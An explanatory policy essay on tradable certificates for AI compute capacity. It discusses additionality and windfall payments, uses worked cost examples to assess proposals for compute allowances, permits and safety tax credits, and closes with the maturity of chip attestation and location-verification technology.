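# Additionality and eligibility rules in tradable certificates for AI compute

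## What a compute certificate is and how it can pay for no change

A compute certificate is a tradable record that a stated amount of AI computing capacity met a stated condition over a stated period. The condition may be a security standard for the data centre or a provenance requirement, such as where the chips were made, where they now operate, or who owns or runs them. Holders of compliant capacity earn certificates and sell them, and the scheme's designers hope that the income persuades more holders to comply. The model is renewable electricity, where producers have sold certificates for more than twenty years. No public scheme appears to exist yet for compute, so designers have to borrow most of the rules from energy and carbon markets.

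Compute certificates also share the main weakness of these markets, which is that a scheme can pay holders without increasing compliant capacity. Some holders met the condition before anyone offered to pay, and others would have met it anyway because a customer, an insurer or a law required it. Energy and carbon regulators discuss this problem as additionality.

### AI compute: who holds it and how to count it

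"Compute" is the usual word for the processing power that companies use to train AI models and to run them for customers afterwards, which the industry calls inference. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres. A few companies own most of them: Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* gives Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle a combined 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI; "hyperscaler" is the trade's name for the largest data-centre operators.)

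The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. By its estimate, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The split between owner and user complicates a certificate scheme because the owner controls the building and knows where the chips are, while the user controls much of what runs on them, so either could plausibly claim to have met the condition.

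The simplest unit is the chip, but chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be very useful. The H100-equivalent instead expresses any collection of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, with the same performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses speeds from specification sheets, but how useful a chip is in practice depends on the job.

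A chip-hour is one H100-equivalent available for one hour, and a chip-year is 8,760 chip-hours. Cloud providers already use a similar unit. Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that they log and bill use by the GPU-hour (the H100 is a type of GPU). But a billed GPU-hour measures use, while a chip-hour here measures availability, because an idle chip in a secure building still meets the security standard.

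Regulators of AI models tend instead to count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into a model. Chip time and operations can be converted into each other, but not exactly. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which 370,000 hours on H100s, or about 42 chip-years, come to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 490 trillion operations per second for each chip. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) uses 134 trillion per second as the H100's maximum at 16-bit precision. The gap probably arises because chip makers publish several speeds for different kinds of arithmetic, and a scheme that counted operations would have to specify which speed it used.

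It would also have to decide which operations belong to a model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that narrow rules let a developer leave out discarded training runs or data preparation and so report a misleadingly small total. A capacity certificate avoids this question because it covers the chips and the period, whatever the chips ran.

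### One certificate from measurement to cancellation

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 H100s in a building that meets the scheme's security standard. In one hour it accumulates 1,000 chip-hours. An auditor, or monitoring equipment that the auditor trusts, confirms the number of chips and the condition of the site. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its location among the things that outsiders can verify today or in the near future.

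A registry then issues 1,000 certificates, each with its own number. Article 19 of the EU's renewable energy directive, *Guarantees of origin for energy from renewable sources*, shows what such a certificate needs to record. It sets the unit at one megawatt-hour and allows only one certificate per unit. Each certificate must state the energy source, the start and end of production, the installation's identity, location, type and capacity, the date it began operating, any public support it received, and the date and country of issue. The body in charge must be independent of production, trade and supply. A compute registry could use nearly all these fields, replacing the energy source with the chip model and adding the certified condition.

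The operator sells the certificates, perhaps to a trader who resells them. At ten cents each, the hour's batch brings in $100. When a buyer uses a certificate, the registry cancels it, permanently removing it from trade. *Mapping GO system management challenges* (2020), from the Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB), the umbrella group for Europe's energy certificate registries, describes cancellation as the step that proves ownership and use of a megawatt-hour. Without it, two companies could rely on the same certificate. European certificates are valid for twelve months after the energy is produced, and any not cancelled expire after eighteen months at the latest.

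The money for certificates can come from a legal quota, under which, say, every large user of compute must cancel certificates for a set share of its chip-hours. The cost then falls on those users and, through their prices, on their customers. The money can also come from voluntary buyers who want to make a claim about their own operations, or from a public agency that buys certificates with tax revenue and cancels them. The certificate is the same in each case, but the source of the money determines who loses when the scheme pays for no change.

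### Certificates, allowances and credits

Two other tradable instruments resemble a compute certificate closely enough to cause confusion.

An allowance is permission to do a limited amount of something under a cap. In a cap-and-trade system, as Bornstein and Bedi describe it, an authority hands out or auctions a fixed number of allowances each year and heavily penalises any company that exceeds its holding. Companies can trade allowances but cannot create them. Most market proposals for compute so far are of this kind, including Christoph's risk-weighted permits for training runs and the permits to build compute that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) examines. A tight, enforced cap limits total activity, so nobody has to check whether a particular allowance changed a particular decision.

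A project earns credits for doing better than a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the scheme. A carbon offset, for example, stands for one tonne of emissions that a project avoided or removed. The buyer uses it to make up for a tonne of its own emissions, but if the project would have gone ahead anyway, nothing has made up for that tonne.

An attribute certificate records only that a unit of something had a given quality. *Offsets and RECs* (2018), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that offset projects must pass tests showing that they go beyond business as usual, including legal, financial, barrier, common-practice and performance tests. Renewable energy certificates have no such requirement. The buyer of an offset may claim to have reduced emissions somewhere else, while the buyer of a renewable energy certificate may claim to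 have used a megawatt-hour of renewable power.

A compute certificate has the form of an attribute certificate. Problems arise when its sponsors expect it to increase the total amount of secure or traceable compute, as a credit is meant to, but check only whether the compute has the attribute.

### Additional capacity and windfall issuance

Capacity is additional if it would not have met the certified condition without the certificate payment. Windfall issuance means issuing certificates to capacity that would have met the condition anyway. Both definitions depend on what a holder would have done without the scheme, which cannot be measured directly.

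An invented case shows what is at stake. A scheme pays $0.10 per certified chip-hour, which is $876 per chip-year. Over one year it certifies 450,000 H100-equivalents:

| Chips certified | Number | Comply without payment? | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that already complied | 200,000 | Yes | $175.2 million |
| New chips that would have complied anyway | 150,000 | Yes | $131.4 million |
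| Chips that comply because of the payment | 100,000 | No | $87.6 million |
| Total | 450,000 | | $394.2 million |

The price is $876 per certified chip-year, but only 100,000 of the certified chip-years are additional, so each additional one cost $394.2 million divided by 100,000, or $3,942. In general, the cost per additional unit is the price divided by the share of certified units that are additional. Here that share is two ninths, so the cost per additional chip-year is 4.5 times the certificate price.

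Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, so this scheme would cover nearly 3% of the world's stock. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted rental price for the group of chips that includes the H100 at $1.60 an hour, sixteen times the certificate price. Ten cents might well persuade an operator to improve the locks and logs at a data center it was going to fill with chips anyway, but it is unlikely to determine whether the data center gets built.

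The 150,000 new chips matter because a rule that admits only capacity entering service after a set date (a vintage date) would end payments for the 200,000 existing chips, but owners of new chips that were going to comply anyway would still be paid. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that buyers had booked every chip due online until August or September 2026. In such a market, a great deal of new capacity comes online without help from certificates.

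The $306.6 million that goes to the first two groups is transferred from buyers to chip holders rather than used up. The real resources spent on compliance are probably much smaller than the total bill. A holder who converts for $876 a year presumably faces a net cost of no more than that, so the net cost of the 100,000 conversions is at most $87.6 million. An economist adding up gains and losses across society might therefore worry less than the buyer does. But a public agency that spends $394.2 million on this scheme cannot spend that money on inspectors. Under a quota, the transfer also taxes users of compute to reward companies, most of them probably very large, that already own compliant chips.

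The table also shows how many chips responded to the payment, which no real administrator would know. The registry's records show 450,000 chips with equally valid certificates, with nothing to distinguish those that responded from the rest. If 50,000 chips had responded instead of 100,000, with the same total certified, the cost per additional chip-year would double to $7,884, but the registry's records would be the same.

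### Accurate certificates and the buyers who want nothing more

None of the 350,000 windfall chips in the example involves fraud. Each met the standard for the full year, the auditor counted it correctly, and the registry issued one certificate per chip-hour. But additionality depends on what the chip's holder would have done without the certificates, which even a perfect audit of the chip doesn't measure.

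Europe's electricity certificates show that a certificate can be sold without helping to get a project built. The European Commission's *Technical assistance to monitor functioning of the guarantees of origin (GO) system* (2025), a study by outside consultants who do not speak for the Commission, found a structural oversupply of certificates. As a result, certificates are at best extra income after a company has already decided to build. Developers welcome the revenue but do not finance projects on it. The consultants did find an indirect effect, because certificates form part of the long-term power purchase contracts that do get wind and solar farms built. Banks will lend against the contract, though, not the certificate, which documents what the contract delivers.

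Many buyers are content with this. The same study found that industrial demand comes mostly from reporting obligations: a company cancels certificates so that it can report its electricity as zero-emission. The accounting rules separate this reporting from claims about effects. The GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, part of the current revision of the rules for purchased electricity, treats a company's own inventory separately from the "consequential" methods used to estimate the emissions that an action avoided.

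Some buyers of compute are similar. A hospital that sends patient records to a rented cluster wants to know that the cluster is secure, and it does not care whether the operator would have secured it anyway. A defence ministry with a rule about chip origin is in the same position. An additionality test would hinder these buyers because it could deny certificates to the operators with the longest record of compliance.

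Power from a shared grid carries no trace of its source, so a factory loses nothing physical by buying certificates from a distant wind farm. Computing is different because each job runs on particular chips in a particular building. If a hospital bought certificates from a secure data centre but kept its records in an insecure one, the certificates would be accurate but would not protect the records. Buyers who want accuracy would therefore need the certificate to come with the capacity they rent. Certificates that trade separately from the chips make more sense for buyers who want to increase the world's supply of compliant compute, and these are the buyers who need additionality.

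Buyers may not know which of these they are getting. The European Commission study reports that households that sign up for green electricity tariffs almost always believe they are helping to build more renewable power, but an oversupplied certificate market gives them little reason to think so. Similarly, in the worked case, a foundation spends $876,000 to cancel 1,000 chip-years and announces that it has made 1,000 more chips secure, although on average its money has secured about 222.

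## What has been proposed for AI compute so far

Proposals to ration compute differ in what they limit. Bornstein and Bedi would give out free allowances for the power that companies use for inference. Christoph would auction permits for the largest training runs. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its writers recommend rather than predict, governments sell permits to build chips. Other proposals would reward safety work. The *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a tax credit for research, and Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) adds credits for customers and preferences in government purchasing.

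None of these proposals would issue a certificate for a chip-hour, but each needs rules for who benefits, by how much, and how to treat those who already comply. Compliance means something different in each row of the table. For example, it means low power use per operation for Bornstein and Bedi and strong safeguards for Christoph.

| Proposal | Unit | Who receives it | What sets the amount | Those who already comply |
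|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and Bedi | Tradable allowance for power used in inference | Companies above a size threshold, free | Output × benchmark × assistance factor | Get spare allowances to sell |
| Christoph | Tradable permit for training compute | Developers of high-stakes runs | A cap, then a risk multiplier for each developer | Need fewer permits from the start |
| AI Futures Project | Tradable permit to build compute | Highest bidders | A cap on growth | Existing chips presumably need no permit |
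| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Tax credit | AI developers | 25% of qualifying research spending | Get nothing unless spending rises, then the full credit |
| Arbel, usage credit | Tax reduction, not traded | Customers of certified AI services | For example, 10% per token | Qualify at once |
| Arbel, procurement | Priority for contracts, not traded | Developers that lead on safety | The government's purchases | Qualify at once |

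Compute futures, contracts that fix today's price for capacity delivered later, trade the price of capacity and certify nothing about it.

### Free allowances for inference

Under Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade plan, a governing body would require every company above a certain number of operations to hold allowances for the power its inference uses. One allowance might cover one megawatt for a year. Training would be exempt because they think a cap on all computing would be unrealistic and damage research. Companies could trade allowances and save spare ones for later years. The allowances would be free because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay.

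Each company's free allocation is

A = O × B × C

Here O is the company's output, measured as the operations it uses for inference. B is the benchmark, the power an efficient company needs per operation. Some carbon markets base their benchmarks on the best 10% of producers. C is an assistance factor. It can be 1 for everyone, or the governing body can raise it for a company that runs on clean energy and lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

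Bornstein and Bedi give the benchmark in watts per operation, but the units only work if it is energy per operation, in joules. Their figures for a chatbot query, 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours and about 800 trillion operations, come to between 1.1 and 1.5 trillionths of a joule per operation. Suppose the benchmark is one trillionth of a joule, the assistance factor is 1, and a company runs 10²⁷ operations of inference in a year, which is roughly their estimate for OpenAI. Its allocation is 10¹⁵ joules, or 278 gigawatt-hours. That is 32 megawatts running all year, so the company receives 32 allowances. If its hardware uses two thirds of the benchmark energy per operation, it needs 21 allowances and can sell 11.

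The formula doesn't account for when the hardware became efficient. A company that bought efficient chips years ago to save on electricity has the same 11 allowances to sell as a company that upgraded because of the scheme. Bornstein and Bedi welcome these sales as income for small, efficient companies. But they also report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, and that lower electricity and water bills gave it a reason to. If the benchmark lagged behind such gains, companies would receive allowances to sell for improvements they were making anyway.

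### Whether the allocation changes how much companies compute

Bornstein and Bedi also claim that their system "provably reduces computations". In their proof, a company chooses x, the number of operations it runs in a year. More operations improve its models, so its loss (a measure of error) is x^(−k), where k sets how quickly performance improves. Each operation costs a. The company therefore maximises −x^(−k) − ax, and without a scheme it runs

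x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now add the allowances. The company's allocation covers F = A/E operations, where E is the power its own hardware needs per operation, and it can buy or sell allowances at a price of b per operation. Each operation now costs a to run and also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b. The company's best choice becomes

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, in the model's arbitrary units, use falls from 10 to 7.07.

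This result does not depend on F. Raising the company's free allocation from 10 to 20 gives it allowances worth another 0.1 but leaves its computing at 7.07, so the larger allocation is only a transfer. With these numbers, any company whose allocation is above 8.28 is better off than it would be with no scheme, which is consistent with Bornstein and Bedi's finding that a large enough allocation raises a company's utility.

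The proof treats F as a fixed number, but in the benchmark formula it isn't fixed. O is the company's own output, so a company that computes more receives more. The next step is an extension of the model and does not come from their paper. Let the allocation follow current use, so that O = x and F = x × (BC/E). An extra operation still costs a + b, but it now also earns BC/E allowances worth b each. Its marginal cost is

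a + b − b(BC/E)

and this replaces a + b in the formula for x.

| Case | BC/E | Marginal cost | Operations run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | n/a | 0.010 | 10.00 |
| Fixed allocation | n/a | 0.020 | 7.07 |
| Allocation follows use, inefficient company | 0.5 | 0.015 | 8.16 |
| Allocation follows use, company at the benchmark | 1.0 | 0.010 | 10.00 |
| Allocation follows use, efficient company | 1.5 | 0.005 | 14.14 |

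A company at the benchmark computes as much as it would without the scheme. The company that could sell 11 of its 32 allowances has a ratio of 1.5 and computes 41% more. At a ratio of 2, an extra operation costs nothing, and the model has no finite answer.

A fixed allowance price probably exaggerates the effect, because expanding companies would sell many spare allowances and the price would fall. Suppose two companies have the same running cost of 0.01 per operation, but one needs two thirds of the benchmark power per operation and the other needs twice the benchmark. Without a scheme, each runs 10 operations. At the allowance price where one company's surplus equals the other's shortage, the efficient company runs 17.3 and the inefficient one 5.8. Total computing rises from 20 to 23.1, while total power, measured in benchmark units, falls from 26.7 to 23.1. Cutting electricity use is one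 of Bornstein and Bedi's aims.

A time lag also weakens the effect. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU's carbon market bases free allocation on a two-year rolling average of output. Under such a rule, half of each operation run today counts toward next year's allocation and half toward the following year's. At a 10% discount rate, the extra allowances are worth about 87% as much as immediate ones. At the same fixed price, the efficient company then runs 12.0 operations instead of 14.14, which is still more than the 10 it would run with no scheme.

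Bornstein and Bedi's theorem does hold for grandfathering, though they choose benchmarks instead. Grandfathering bases a company's allocation on its past use, which the company can no longer change, but it also gives the most allowances to the companies that used the most.

A compute certificate works the same way, since any payment per certified chip-hour makes it cheaper to run more certified chips. That is fine if the sponsors want a larger amount of secure compute. If they want existing compute to become more secure without the total growing, part of their money goes to growth they don't want.

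### Permits for training runs and for new chips

Christoph's permits cover training instead of inference. A regulator uses compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which runs are high-stakes, and caps the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers need tradable permits, measured in units of compute, for these runs. A risk multiplier adjusts how many permits a run requires, so a developer needs fewer per unit of compute if independent evaluators find strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse. Christoph compares this to bank regulation, where riskier assets require more capital.

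Christoph gives no formula for the multiplier, and its scale affects how much compute the cap allows. Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits and a run with a multiplier of 1 needs one permit per unit of compute. If every developer earns a multiplier of 0.5, the 100 permits cover 200 units. To hold actual compute at 100 units, the regulator would have to forecast the average multiplier before issuing permits, or rescale the multipliers so that they average 1. The drawback of rescaling is that a developer's discount shrinks as its rivals become safer.

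A developer that had strong safeguards before the scheme began gets the discount on its first run. If permits cost $1 million each and the developer trains on 10 units at a multiplier of 0.5, it saves $5 million without changing anything. The cap still limits compute as intended, provided the regulator allowed for the discounts when setting it. The saving is a problem if the scheme's sponsors also expect the discount to raise safety spending. Christoph does expect this, since the multiplier is meant to let firms lower their costs through safety effort.

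Christoph's evidence from carbon markets has a similar gap, because it doesn't show how far emissions would have fallen without the EU's system. Emissions covered by the system have fallen by roughly 47% since it began in 2005, though in its early years regulators issued too many permits and prices crashed. Christoph is more cautious about compute, and warns that developers could split their workloads to stay below the threshold. To deter this, Christoph proposes random audits with escalating penalties.

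*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and five colleagues, puts the permit earlier, when a company wants to build. In the scenario, a group of countries that includes the US and China agrees to let production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. Permits go to the highest bidders, who can resell them. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a US cap for 2032 of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, with robot permits at about $200,000 each. That compute cap is more than 300 times Epoch AI's estimate of the world's total stock at the end of 2025.

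The state pays the permit revenue to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats the permits and dividend together as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income. The paper also finds the permits harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because the company has to pay before it builds.

Chips already in service presumably need no permit, since the permit is a condition for building. If a new chip costs its purchase price plus a permit, an equivalent old chip becomes more valuable by up to the price of the permit. Companies that expect the scheme therefore have a reason to build before it starts. Countries also dispute how to treat what they already have. On robots, where China is ahead, the reviewer expects the US to object to any cap based on the number each country has when the agreement begins, and expects China to lose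 ground under a cap based on population. The reviewer doesn't see an obvious compromise.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, *AI 2040* suggests that if production of ordinary consumer chips heads towards twice its current level, governments could require permits for those chips but leave uncapped any chips that manufacturers had redesigned so that they can't train AI. The exemption would then be worth as much as the permit it replaces. A manufacturer whose chips could never train AI would presumably get it too, without redesigning anything.

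### A tax credit with a baseline

The proposal closest to an additionality rule is a tax credit from Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would repay 25% of what an AI developer invests in research on security and responsible development, across eight areas that include protection against unauthorised access. To qualify, the developer must spend more than it did the previous year, a condition the group calls "maintenance of effort". It must also publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them, and keep a public policy on managing its models' risks. The Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme, which would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), the group began lobbying Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in that year's budget package.

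In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for the same group, Haykel says the previous-year rule ensures that the credit encourages new investment instead of subsidising existing investment. The accompanying example doesn't support this. A fictional developer, Matrix, receives a 25% credit on all $40 million of its qualifying spending, or $10 million. The previous year's figure determines only whether Matrix qualifies. The next table compares Haykel's method with a credit that pays only for the increase, using several possible figures for the previous year.

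| Matrix's spending last year | Increase this year | Credit on all spending | Credit per dollar of increase | Credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $0 | $0 | n/a | $0 |
| $38 million | $2 million | $10 million | $5.00 | $0.5 million |
| $30 million | $10 million | $10 million | $1.00 | $2.5 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $10 million | $0.50 | $5 million |

The rule also has a cliff. If Matrix spent $40 million last year, spending one dollar more this year brings in $10 million. The rule rewards uneven spending too. A developer that spends $40 million every year never qualifies, while one that alternates between $20 million and $60 million spends the same in total but collects $15 million every second year.

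Paying only for increases in security research spending would remove the cliff and most of the cost, but it wouldn't make those increases additional. AI companies are growing quickly, and many would probably spend more each year without the credit. Requiring a public risk policy also changes little, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have one, as Haykel notes.

Haykel is also unclear about how much the credit is worth. The example treats the $10 million as income on which Matrix pays no tax, which at the US federal corporate rate of 21% would save Matrix $2.1 million, or about 5% of its research spending. A true credit would take the full $10 million, or about 25% of that spending, off its tax bill. A 5% subsidy is much less likely to change a research budget than a 25% one.

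Haykel suggests that the tax credit for safety research could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for a developer that makes a loss and owes no tax. A tradeable credit would be something like a certificate for safety research, not for compute, because it would cover research spending rather than the condition of a data centre. An operator that installed better locks and monitoring at its data centre would earn no credit unless the work counted as research.

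### Credits and preferences without a baseline

Arbel also wants a tax credit for safety research, but states no baseline for it. The proposal follows the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research into treatments for rare diseases. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they chose to spend it on. AI developers are in a similar position. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by Arbel's account, gave the team 1% or 2%.

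This is a reasonable but limited answer to the windfall objection. If companies would do very little safety research without the credit, most of what it pays for will be new, and we can know that without a careful baseline. The argument depends on the low figure being accurate, and on companies not finding more research to call "safety" once the label is worth money. Arbel accepts that safety and capability research are hard to separate, since scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. He thinks it would be irrational for companies to build elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies into capability research, but a company could leave its research as it was and classify more of it as safety. Arbel says that a companion paper, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, designs audits to address this problem. That paper also proposes taking back tax benefits from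 unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety work.

Arbel's usage credit would give businesses that subscribe to an AI service with a safety certificate a tax reduction of, for example, 10% per token (the unit of text by which providers often charge). Foreign developers could qualify too, and Arbel hopes they would improve their systems to keep American customers, as appliance makers did when the US gave tax advantages to efficient appliances. Customers who already bought from a certified provider would get the reduction without changing anything, so the credit would have an effect only when a customer switches provider or a provider raises its standards to win customers.

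Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for government purchasing, under which developers that lead on safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. The windfall problem is less serious here, because a department that buys a secure service gets the security whether or not the preference caused it. But it would be a mistake for officials to count the contracts as evidence that the preference made the industry safer.

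Arbel supports recognition schemes by citing the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Voluntary Protection Programs, which give participating workplaces a flag and a public listing. Injury rates at these workplaces are about 50% below the industry average, which Arbel takes as a sign that the programs work. But safe workplaces are the most likely to apply and be accepted, so some of that gap, perhaps a lot of it, would exist without the recognition.

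Governments can also subsidise location. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes a federal program to speed up data-centre construction in chosen parts of the US, with shared investment in electricity supply. But companies are already building data centres rapidly, and some would have chosen the same regions without help. The paper also gives a good reason to subsidise security, which is that a company that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind its American rivals.

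### A requirement with no payment

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project also proposes a rule that avoids the windfall problem by paying nobody. The government would set minimum shares for how companies use their compute, for example 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. A company that already gives 25% of its compute to safety research would change nothing and receive nothing, so a wrong guess about what companies would have done anyway would waste no public money.

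To deal with capability research relabelled as safety work, the proposal would require companies to publish their code and results, with limited exceptions, so that any advance in capability also goes to their competitors. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project is really about safety. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability research, and would rise once the rules seemed to work. The proposal acknowledges that companies may keep their best methods out of research they have to share.

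Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This rule could easily be extended to let a company that falls short buy the difference from one with surplus safety research, which would turn the minimum into a tradable quota. A company already above 25% would have something to sell, and the scheme would then need a baseline.

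## Deciding what to certify and who may apply

A baseline is meaningful only after the designer has decided what a certificate certifies, what it counts and who may earn it. If installed chips can't be made to meet the certificate's condition, the payment can affect only future purchases. It may have no effect if the applicant doesn't control what has to change.

### Conditions that installed chips can meet

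Holders of installed chips can meet some safety and provenance conditions without buying new hardware, but not all of them.

| Condition | What holders of installed chips can do | What needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence | Add locks, logs and seals around the servers | Protection inside the chip |
| Secured model weights | Tighten the site; switch on encrypted processing where the chip supports it | Encrypted processing on chips that lack it |
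| Verified workload reports | Perhaps attach outside monitors, once somebody builds them | Reports from the chip itself |
| Place of manufacture | Nothing | Everything: only the next purchase can change |
| Location | Install a software check, or ship the chips elsewhere | Nothing |
| Ownership | Sell the chips or reorganise the company | Nothing |

Tamper evidence means that anyone who opens or alters the hardware leaves a trace. The research group IFP proposes building it into chips by adding a second processor that checks how the chip is used, inside an enclosure that would wipe its secrets and disable the chip if someone broke in. IFP thinks three years of research and about $30 million could take the design far enough for industry to finish it. For servers already in use, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof enclosures among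 the things engineers still have to design and manufacture, so for now tamper evidence for installed chips relies on ordinary building security.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. Any operator can protect them better by improving staff checks and network security. Confidential computing also helps, because the chip keeps data and code hidden even from the software of the company running the machine. Intel's documentation for its checking service lists Nvidia's H100 and the newer B200 as supported, so a payment could persuade holders of these chips to turn the feature on.

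Workload reports, which state what the chips ran, are much further from use. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit taps to the cables between installed chips and compare the traffic with what the operator declared. The strongest versions, though, would need redesigned hardware beside the chip. IFP says developers currently cannot prove how they trained a model or what safeguards they added without giving outsiders full access to the model.

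Because an installed chip's origin is fixed, a certificate for place of manufacture could affect only future purchases, and perhaps only slightly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, most of them in countries allied with the US. A certificate for chips from allied countries would probably go to most of the chips that Western companies would have bought without it.

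A chip's location usually becomes a problem because the chip is already in a permitted country but its owner can't easily prove it. Paying for location alone would reward the owner for leaving the chip where it is, whereas paying for a working location check could lead the owner to set one up. The check needs no new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only have to update the firmware, the basic software on the chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting up a simple system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, assesses a fuller system backed by physical inspections and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

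Ownership is a weak condition because it is easy to change on paper. As Burga notes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for as little as a few thousand dollars. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, has mapped the corporate structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny. The customer can matter as much as the owner, so a chip can fall out of compliance without being moved or sold. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 can require a data centre to get a licence for chips already on site if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China.

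### Evidence and how mature it is

Signed measurements, which engineers call attestation, are the most direct evidence about a chip. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When a checker sends a request, the chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the result with the key. The checker then compares the measurements with reference values for a genuine, unaltered chip. This shows which chip answered and how its owner has configured it, but not who is renting it.

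Nvidia sells attestation as part of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. The service can monitor chips of the H100's generation, but it offers attestation only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A scheme that required attestation through Fleet Intelligence would therefore exclude H100s, even though they can produce a signed measurement that Intel's service can check. It would be better for the scheme to specify the evidence it needs and accept any product that can supply it.

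According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a figure that no outsider has checked. Even if each chip were worth three H100s, together they would make up under 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. The chips' keys are also a weak point. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary who has a chip may be able to extract its key, and they propose identifying chips by their physical quirks instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests.

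Location checks use the same keys. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and nothing is faster, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be no more than 150 kilometres from the server. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but would need a copy of the chip's key at a nearby place to make a distant chip seem near.

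Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the location check's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so the check can't distinguish between neighbouring data centres. That accuracy is enough for a condition about which country a chip is in, but a scheme that pays for secure buildings would need other evidence that the chip is inside one.

The industry disagrees about whether location checks are ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the law, Nvidia staff told him they could track chips but never put it in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (companies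 that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. The announcement seems to settle whether the technology is feasible, but not whether it works against a determined smuggler. CSET expects the technology to generate leads for investigators, but thinks its shortcomings have had too little attention.

The proposed Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory system for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Senate's original version required location checks within 180 days but left tamper prevention and workload verification to a year-long study, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The technology for location checks is more mature than the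 technology for the other two.

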